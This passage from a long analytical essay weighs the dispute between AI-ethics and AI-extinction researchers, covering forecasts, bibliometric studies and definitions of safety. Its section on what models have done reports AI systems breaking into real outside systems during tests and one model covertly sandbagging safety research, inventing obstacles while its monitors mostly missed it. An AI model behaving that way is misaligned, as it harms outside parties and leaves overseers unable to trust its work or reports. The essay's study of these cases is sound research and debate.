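If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by an amount that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. In all groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. The results show no consistent distraction but cannot rule out a small one, so the article's title is a little too confident. The results are still strong evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

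The experiments measured what individuals felt just after reading five short texts, not effects on funding or legislation. Participants could rate both dangers highly because ratings don't force a choice, but a minister has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also draws this distinction, contrasting the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms.

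The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is more plausible where time or places are limited. The two-day Bletchley summit had been set up to discuss frontier AI, which left little time for a delegate who wanted to discuss welfare algorithms. The claim is less plausible for effective altruist grants. Without the fear of extinction, those donors would probably have bought more bed nets or funded work on pandemics, and few would have paid for audits of hiring software.

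*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and thinks research on them could in principle help with present harms. But it argues that the focus on extinction becomes a distraction once somebody multiplies a small probability of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, because no violation of a living person's rights can then matter as much. AlgorithmWatch prefers to assess how particular systems affect people's rights and to investigate them in use, as it did when it tested how chatbots handled questions about German and Swiss elections.

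This is a fair criticism of anyone who sets priorities by Bostrom's calculation alone. It doesn't apply to people who fear AI because it might kill the eight billion people alive today, or who never do such a calculation. Even someone who cared only about extinction would have reasons to care about present harms. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which rights violations weaken democracy and weak democracies fail to cooperate, leaving humanity unable to deal with larger threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the political and social damage AI does now could worsen other existential risks. Both works acknowledge that nobody has measured how strong these links are.

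Campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people would rather not think about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see themselves in the story. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, the extinction framing has been poor at capturing public attention, which makes it less plausible that it has drawn attention away from present harms.

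### Ancestry in eugenics

In April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published "The TESCREAL bundle" by Gebru and Émile Torres. The acronym covers seven ideologies. Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and extropianism was an early and very optimistic branch of it. Singularitarians look forward to an explosion in machine intelligence, and modern cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

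Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI comes from these overlapping ideologies, which descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the eugenicists' prejudices, including racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread in the movement. As a result, they argue, the movement builds systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and it uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

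Parts of the history are accurate. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His 2002 paper defining existential risk listed "dysgenic" pressures among the possible dangers. He meant that less intelligent people might have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to arrive before this mattered. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s.

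The links to the other ideologies are weaker. Effective altruism began with a pledge to give money to the world's poorest people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label tells us anything, and objects that it treats several philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom some critics consider a perfect example of it, has compared slowing AI down to murder, while Yudkowsky, another supposed member, called in *Time* in 2023 for everyone to shut it all down. Gebru and Torres reply that the two camps share a belief in AGI as the route to utopia or apocalypse. Even if they do, a label that fits both can't be used to predict which policies a person will support.

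Norbert Wiener is also hard to place in this genealogy. In 1959, before the movements in the bundle existed, he described a machine that pursues the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it. His argument does not depend on any view about improving the human species.

Even an accurate genealogy of these ideas would not show that the danger is imaginary. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly to study heredity for eugenic purposes. Researchers now use the same methods to measure racial bias in algorithms. Gebru and Torres could answer that they are not judging ideas only by their origins, because they claim the prejudices persist and affect what people build. That claim is more important, but statements by a few prominent men are weak evidence for the attitudes of more than a thousand researchers. Establishing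 that claim would require studies of how people in the field choose projects, treat colleagues and test their systems.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, uses the history to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. This is a narrower claim than one about everyone who worries about extinction. Globaia, an organisation that has diagrammed the lineage, notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with them holds all the views. The paper's practical advice does not depend on the lineage. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety protocols, rather than a machine meant to do everything. Safety engineers such as Dobbe give similar advice for their own reasons, and so, in effect, does Yudkowsky when he asks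 companies not to build AGI.

### The interests of AI companies

A company might want people to think its product could end the world because that makes the product sound immensely powerful, which attracts investors. An established company might also benefit from rules against future catastrophes, which may leave its current business unaffected or require licences that cost it less than they cost a newcomer. Critics conclude that the public should discount such warnings, and that the framing helps the industry no matter who repeats it. The *Nature* editorial made a similar argument, and Gebru has asked why anyone should believe people who praise AI's potential, invest heavily in it and then warn of its dangers.

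Sam Altman gave critics of the extinction framing evidence for their case in May 2023, when he told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Loi and colleagues argue that companies lose nothing by warning about extinction, because they keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't.

This leaves out a third possibility, that governments believe the warning and stop the company. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies played down evidence that their products were dangerous, because alarmed officials tend to regulate. AI companies have often done the same when lawmakers were about to act on a warning. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety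 sponsored the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but only after lawmakers had amended it. Newsom cited the burden on California's companies and objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

Many people who fear extinction want rules that no AI company could like. The activist group PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced development, and the founder of its American branch spoke at a 2026 demonstration called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In November 2026 a group of non-profits that included the consumer organisation Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models. The insurance publication Claims Journal reports in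 *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit quotes company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity, which weakens the argument that such warnings are free advertising.

The companies' interest is a good reason to give their leaders' testimony less weight, but it is not a reason to discount the testimony of people without such an interest. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 largely so that he could speak freely about AI.

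The critics have a stronger argument that the framing has helped the industry, whatever anyone intended. A company leader can sign a statement about extinction and then oppose the bill that follows. The *Nature* editorial also warned that tales of all-powerful machines push countries into a race to build them first, and something similar happened among companies. The founders of OpenAI and later of Anthropic said they feared what careless developers might do with advanced AI, and effective altruist donors gave both companies money partly because of that fear. If the danger is real, some of the people most worried about it acted in good faith and still helped to bring it closer.

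### The evidence for extinction

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has called the idea that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Many critics argue from this that governments should not make extinction a priority, because priorities should be based on evidence and the probability of extinction is based on guesses about machines that nobody has built. Loi and colleagues add that the odds of an AI catastrophe come from asking experts for their opinions, not from repeated trials like coin tosses, so a percentage makes an opinion look like a measurement.

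The critics are right about the false precision. But a confident claim that the risk is negligible is also an opinion, and nobody can measure how often human extinction happens, because no one would be left to record it. *Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of rain would not stop a picnic, but the same chance of a crash on each flight would ground an airline. So it matters a great deal whether the probability of extinction is one in ten, one in a thousand or one in a billion.

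#### What forecasters think

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. The rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another. The tournament counted the death of a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe.

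| By 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and that few people changed their minds. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

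Neither group is a neutral sample. About 42 per cent of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. One reader also suggested that an academic who volunteers to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers is probably more open than most to unusual ideas.

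The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. A member of the institute's staff, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But nobody had tested this. Taken literally, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent means about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If asking for odds lowered that estimate only a thousandfold, the figure would be about 30,000.

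Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what AI achieved on four measures, and specialists 24.6 per cent. In July 2025 an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6 per cent.

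These misses don't establish that the specialists are right about extinction. Both groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, partly because both expected too much of green technology. Participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about existential risk. Those most and least worried about AI had given similar forecasts on most of the short-term questions, so the answers provide little evidence for favoring one side over the other.

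The pattern has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and so isn't neutral, but his predictions were public and he counts his failures. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 per cent by September that year. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for an AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and that its AI agents had found it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated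 progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

That record badly weakens one version of the sceptical case, that talk of superhuman machines was hype and very capable AI was many decades away. It supports the premise, in the older argument for AI risk, that people will build systems far more capable than themselves. It is much weaker evidence about whether those systems would want to harm anyone, or could. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect so far on employment or economic output. AI's success on tests has run well ahead of its effects on the world, and the extinction argument is about those effects.

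#### What models have done

In 2022 there were few examples of AI systems taking serious actions that nobody wanted. By the end of 2026 AI companies themselves had published many. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

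In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its staff had seen the model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They gave it matched coding tasks and varied only the stated purpose. It completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when told the work was meant to make AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when told it was safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect this. An earlier model showed almost no such gap. The gap grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

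These reports answer some objections. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a polemic against speculation about AI, sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue a set goal could invent the idea of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. The argument for AI risk never required this, only that a system may do harm as a means to whatever goal it has. Claude, for example, broke into other people's computers because it was trying to finish a test.

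They also show that misbehaviour doesn't have to be obvious. Several companies plan to use AI to make later AI safe, and a model that secretly does poor safety research could undermine that plan. By Christiano's definition such a model is misaligned, since it is not trying to do what its operator wants. But the model seems to have had ethical objections and hidden them, which is almost the reverse of the paperclip story. OpenAI found that the drop in quality coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and said that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases.

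Neither report comes close to showing that AI will cause extinction. The Claude models broke into systems to complete assigned tasks, and nothing in the four cases suggests that they sought power for themselves or tried to avoid being switched off. A safety engineer would add that the accident also required a badly configured test. In both reports, people discovered the behaviour and still had full control over whether to run or retrain the model. Companies choose which incidents to investigate and publish, so we can't infer from the reports how common such behaviour is. The reports do support the premise that it is hard to give a capable system a goal it will pursue safely. No one has tested whether a much more capable system could defeat everybody who tried to stop it, and such a test would be too dangerous to run.

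Some critics think the story fails at this last step. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised people simply not to build a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Blake Richards and others have pointed out that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, which would give humanity many chances to reconsider. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can't rely on chances that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money and persuade or deceive people. There are earlier chances, but they help only if someone takes them. The pause letter asked companies to take one in 2023, and none of the leading companies did.

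The evidence justifies more concern than Mitchell's phrase suggests, but much less confidence than the specialists' percentages imply. The final step from misbehaviour to extinction is still "speculative", but there is now evidence that capable AI systems sometimes work against the people who run them.

### A political question in technical terms

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* titled *AI safety on whose terms?* They accepted the aim of making advanced AI safe but objected to who was defining the task. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and governments were about to set their own priorities.

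They argued that the dangers of an AI system come from the society around it as well as from the software. They considered the prevailing research agenda inadequate because it dealt mainly with the software. They concluded that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions that build and use it, could limit the dangers of present or future AI.

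Suppose every AI is aligned in Christiano's sense, and a dictator buys ten million copies of one. The technical problem has been solved, but the danger has grown because the dictator no longer depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Making the model more obedient would not help. People would need laws, rival centres of power, or an agreement not to build such a thing, and they would have to debate these as they do other political questions.

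The best reply is that political decisions can't replace technical work either. A parliament can ban AI systems from deceiving their auditors, but someone still has to find out whether a system is doing so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect when GPT-6 Astra held back. Lazar and Nelson show that technical work is insufficient, but not that it is unnecessary or should wait. Many technical researchers would agree. Critch and Krueger, for example, had already proposed research on AI systems that serve several people with conflicting wishes.

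Other critics thought Lazar and Nelson's remedy would make the term "AI safety" useless. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund called it absurd to use one term for both preventing the end of civilisation and deciding how many women in headscarves should appear when a user asks for a picture of a car mechanic. The problems are different, and a researcher who can solve one may know nothing about the other. But Solana chose a trivial example, and few readers would find it absurd to call it a safety problem that Dutch families lost their homes after false accusations of fraud.

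In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces the wide meaning of "safety" to conventional safety science, which is much older than the study of AI catastrophe, so the meaning is not a recent invention that activists forced on a settled term. Wang points out that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson oversaw, put safety under its first principle in October 2022. Safety there meant limiting the use of data, commissioning independent audits and preventing harms that included discrimination.

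Some researchers who study social harm also objected to Lazar and Nelson's strategy. Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, wrote *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* just after Kamala Harris said in a London speech that AI safety should cover the full range of dangers, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Many people welcomed the speech, but Chen thought it still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". A company can offer a safe version of a product, but workers may want the right to refuse a system that watches them in order to pay them less, and making the system safer would not give them that right.

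Experts can't settle these disagreements by ranking the dangers, because they rank them differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists from many countries to pick, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most worried them for the period from 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent chose them. The concentration of power followed with 23.5 per cent, then disinformation with 22.1 per cent, while the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities tied at 21.6 per cent. Loss of control might have ranked higher over a longer period. Even so, a government that took its priorities from these specialists would have to choose which of them to follow, and the people affected by that choice have as good a claim to a say in it as the specialists do.

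## What studies of the research literature show about the divide, 2020 to 2026

Several teams have each sorted hundreds or thousands of papers on AI safety. In the peer-reviewed literature, they found little about extinction and a great deal about ordinary software failures, which suggests that the fear of extinction has not taken over academic work in the field. But most of these reviews left out the forums and preprints where people who fear extinction often publish.

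### What papers on AI safety are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of academic papers. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about some stage of a system's life, such as its design or deployment. This produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk, from most to least common:

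1. *Noise and outliers.* A program misreads blurred photographs, or learns from wrongly labelled ones.
2. *Lack of monitoring.* Nobody can see how a model reaches its decisions.
3. *System misspecification.* The designers misunderstood what people needed the system to do.
4. *Lack of control enforcement.* The system's goals differ from what people want.
5. *Unsafe exploration.* It does damage while it learns.
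6. *Adversarial attacks.* Someone alters its inputs or training data to make it fail.
7. *Non-stationary distributions.* The world changes after training.
8. *Undesirable behaviour.* It rewrites its own code, for example, or resists correction.

The last and smallest group of papers discusses existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety mostly continues the work of older fields such as aviation safety. They support further research on existential risk but argue against defining the field by it, because doing so may put off researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general.

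The result depends a good deal on the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so a paper on blurred photographs could qualify by using it and including a sentence about the need for safe AI. The review therefore shows how much research fits a broad meaning of AI safety, but not what people usually mean by the phrase. Leveson, the safety engineer, would probably say that much of the largest group concerns reliability rather than safety.

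The review's omissions bias the result in the same direction. It leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, a limitation stated in the paper. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit and less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Critch and Krueger had also pointed out that fear of extinction can motivate papers on smaller problems. The review is good evidence that the catastrophe account had not displaced other work in journals and conferences by late 2023, but it doesn't measure how many of the researchers were worried about extinction.

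### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller looked for groups of researchers who never work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442.

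Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to form links with others of their own kind. If four of ten co-author pairs both worked on safety, four both worked on ethics, and two had one person from each community, homophily would be 80 per cent, because eight of the ten links stay within a community. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1 per cent. If people from two groups of similar size paired up at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

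Some of this agreement is inevitable, however, because the labels come from the same papers as the links. If a lawyer and an engineer write two papers together on AI deception and nothing else in the sample, both are labelled safety authors, and their collaboration counts as a link within one community even though they come from different professions. Every link across the divide must involve at least one person who has used both sets of keywords, because a shared paper counts towards both authors' labels. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling also removes the built-in agreement, so the comparison can't correct for it.

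People who have used both sets of keywords make up 51 per cent of the authors in the network. The published percentages for safety authors (73.5), ethics authors (68.2) and the whole network (83.1) are consistent with each other only if the calculation used just two groups, so it seems to have assigned each of these mixed authors to one group. Someone who divided their time almost equally between the subjects would then count as belonging to only one.

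The keywords are also crude. "Interpretability", "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "AI governance" are on the ethics list. A proposal for regulating the most powerful models could therefore count towards ethics, and a fairness paper that mentions validation gains a safety keyword. On 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent. The language model then removed many irrelevant papers, but keyword counts still determined which side a paper was on.

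Roytburg and Miller also dropped everyone with only one paper in the sample, which cut the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. This probably did not exaggerate the divide. Only about 9 per cent of those dropped were mixed, and co-authors who appear on a single paper always share its label, so keeping them would probably have raised homophily. But the results describe established researchers better than newcomers. The share of mixed authors among those who remained is high partly because they have more papers, and each paper is another chance to use a word from the other list.

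The paper's abstract also claims that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results seem to be about authors, not papers. Two people who have never worked together may still be connected through a chain of co-authors. The 5 per cent of authors with the most links lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. When the safety and ethics labels were random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most networks of this kind are connected by a few prolific people, so the concentration is very little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

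A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9 per cent of the pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author. Random labels would give 21.5 per cent, which suggests some separation. But the figure is only 15.0 per cent for two ethics authors, compared with 23.6 per cent for two safety authors. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other, possibly because ethics research is spread over many small groups.

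The two communities probably collaborate less than one would expect from their shared interests, but 83.1 per cent is a poor measure of the gap. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites the study behind that figure as evidence that each community mostly cites its own members, but the study counted co-authors and deliberately avoided citations.

The two papers also recommend nearly opposite remedies. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends that authors state what they are aligning and how they measure it, and that conferences recruit separate reviewers for each kind of alignment. Roytburg and Miller want mixed panels of reviewers, and tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Specialist reviewers would catch more technical mistakes, but researchers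 would have less reason to learn what the other community knows.

### How often the fields discuss each other

People can read and argue with one another without writing papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by the two researchers who wrote "AI Safety for Everyone", looks for such exchanges in a sample that runs to July 2025. The sample contains 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. This time it includes preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, but it still leaves out the forums.

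A language model read each paper and scored it on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. The papers fell into four groups based on these scores.

| How the paper treats the other field | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions it in passing or not at all | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Places its concerns alongside its own, without much discussion | 1.4% | 2.7% |
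| Discusses it and works on a shared problem | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Discusses it and rejects its approach | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The study calls the first group "disengagement" and describes it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, which is too strong for most of these papers. Someone writing about blurred photographs has no particular reason to bring up a dispute over extinction. Without similar figures for other neighbouring fields, we can't tell whether 95 per cent is unusual.

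In the smaller groups, which contain only 163 papers, ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's approach. Some ethics papers argued, for instance, that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that many systems in use don't have. Safety papers were more likely to mention ethics than ethics papers were to mention safety, but usually only in passing.

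The fields engage with each other most directly on value alignment. About 30 per cent of the papers that work on a shared problem deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. The shared-problem papers on moral reasoning typically take a method from safety research, such as training a model to predict what people will approve of, and discuss whose approval it should predict. Papers that reject the other side's approach often criticize the same method, on the grounds that conflicting values probably cannot be combined into a single target. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making models robust against attack, but none of the papers in the other two groups do.

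The sorting is less certain than the decimals make it look. The researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves and agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figure isn't an independent check.

### What "value alignment" means in computer science

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed how scholars use the term "value alignment". They searched a database for computer science papers published up to November 2023 and followed references to find more. They collected 172 papers and read 85 in full. Researchers began publishing on the subject in earnest around 2015, soon after Russell and MIRI started using the word "alignment".

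About a quarter of the papers cite Bostrom, and superintelligence is a frequent reason for concern. McKinlay and colleagues nevertheless conclude that superintelligence isn't even most of the problem, because the harm a system does depends on its effects, not its intelligence. They found a broader worry about autonomy. The more a system does without supervision, the harder it is to foresee what it will do, correct it, and know how it will change its users.

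They define value alignment as a continuing process between people and machines. In the first stage, people express their values, settle conflicts among themselves and turn the result into something a machine can act on. In the second, which they call calibration, people and machines look for signs that the system no longer fits and adjust it, after which they may have to begin again. For example, a social media user might want entertainment this year but less time online next year. A feed that matched the first wish would then become misaligned even if its software stayed the same.

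Treating alignment as an ongoing process differs from the approach in the early literature on superintelligence, in which people had to choose the right goal before switching the machine on. It also differs from Christiano's definition, which requires only that an AI try to do what its operator wants. It is closer to how safety engineers monitor a system in use. But a process needs some test of whether it is working, and McKinlay and colleagues found no standard tests. Researchers usually invented their own. In one, a simulated agent had to learn to throw a rubbish bag towards the bin and not into another agent's path. That test can confirm that the agent has learned to be considerate, but not that it can handle a real conflict of values.

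The papers also often did not meet the definition. Most dealt with aligning one machine with one person and left out conflicts between people, the gap Roff had complained about in 2017. Much more work addressed how to make a machine learn values than which values to choose. Few studies tested whether a system was aligned with the people using it, and most assumed that society would hand important decisions to machines.

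These scholars belong to a tradition that people who feared extinction helped develop. The review includes papers by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, and one of its most influential works is the Berkeley paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot learns what a human wants. Three quarters of the papers don't cite Bostrom, but many use a method that Russell's group developed partly because of arguments like Bostrom's. Concern about superintelligence therefore seems to have helped start this literature without determining most of what it now discusses.

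One person sorted all the material, and the review covers only papers in English. It also omits the forums, as McKinlay and colleagues point out, so it leaves out the thinking of many people who work on value alignment at AI companies.

### Why academics and safety researchers keep apart

Paper counts show some distance between communities but can't explain it. The publication Transformer asked academics and safety researchers about the distance between them. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared her colleagues' attitude to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Some claims on LessWrong made this suspicion worse. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, wrote on the forum that established academics who read these claims could conclude that its members were very confident and knew very little.

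Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning conferences, and reported three answers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, explained that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

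That is reasonable if the forecast is right and the research is sound, but outside review is one of the main ways to find out whether it is sound. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods because they ignored the conferences where others had presented them. Researchers who repeat work in this way lose the time they meant to save by skipping the literature.

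Other researchers have compared work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers tended to see what they hoped to see. People who already expect AI to turn against us might likewise read too much into a model's odd behaviour, especially if all their reviewers expect it too.

Academic review also has serious faults. It is slow and unpaid, and reviewers have handed so much of the work to ChatGPT that one leading conference condemned the practice. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and many academics believe they would have to join a company to study them. Yet companies restrict what their staff may publish. One former OpenAI employee described lawyers and communications staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get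 approved.

The distance may be shrinking. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and says academia has no shortage of them. But these accounts come from a handful of people and mainly concern the gap between university computer scientists and safety researchers. They don't explain why researchers who study discrimination so rarely write with those who study loss of control.

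### Should one field cover every harm?

The broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour, research that aims to reduce harm from AI, would remove the boundary. They begin with the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between *manifest* and *operative* concepts. A manifest concept is the one people believe they are using, and an operative concept is the one that guides how they apply a word. A teacher may believe she marks for understanding, her manifest concept of good work, when in practice she marks for neat handwriting, her operative one.

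They think AI safety has a similar mismatch. Its researchers readily agree that the field is about preventing harm, and Wikipedia defines it that way, but the same article adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Some introductions use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, and people often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. All this shows how some prominent people and organisations talk, but the review of 383 papers suggests that ordinary researchers may already work with a broader concept of safety, whatever they call it.

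Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept it would be best to have. They propose two tests:

- *Does it explain why the field's typical projects belong together?* Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and a definition based on future catastrophes would exclude much of it. A definition based on engineering methods would exclude the philosophical argument that an AI might seek power. Preventing harm covers both.
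- *Would using it reduce harm?* They think so, because the broad definition rules out no useful project in advance.

They also argue that the second test can act as gatekeeping. If two teams run the same experiment on a present-day model, under the catastrophe account a team's work counts as safety research only if the team adds that the result will carry over to far more powerful systems. People who already accept the account are the most likely to add that claim.

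Their own definition has a milder version of this problem, because it depends on a project's aim. Under it, if one team makes a program better at reading blurred photographs to prevent accidents, and another does the same to sell more cameras, only the first is doing AI safety. Still, people with very different views about the future can honestly say they aim to prevent harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the objection that so broad a field would lose its focus, first by pointing out that their definition excludes some research. Research on how to use AI to improve political representation is valuable but isn't about preventing harm. The same goes for work on whether a company has any right to make certain decisions, or on justice for people whom an algorithm has already wronged. These exclusions make the definition less empty, but they also leave out part of what researchers on social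 harm care about most, including some of their questions about power.

The second reply is that catastrophic risks would lose only their automatic priority. But somebody would still have to compare the dangers, and specialists rank them very differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while they resist regulation. But the broad definition would let companies count routine product improvements as safety spending. If a government set aside £10 million for AI safety, for example, a company could apply for some of it to make its image software more accurate, which it would have done anyway to please customers.

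A broad field can still have focused specialties, though. Medicine covers both heart disease and cancer, and cardiologists are still experts with their own training, journals and budgets. The objection is therefore stronger against some of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice than against their definition. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

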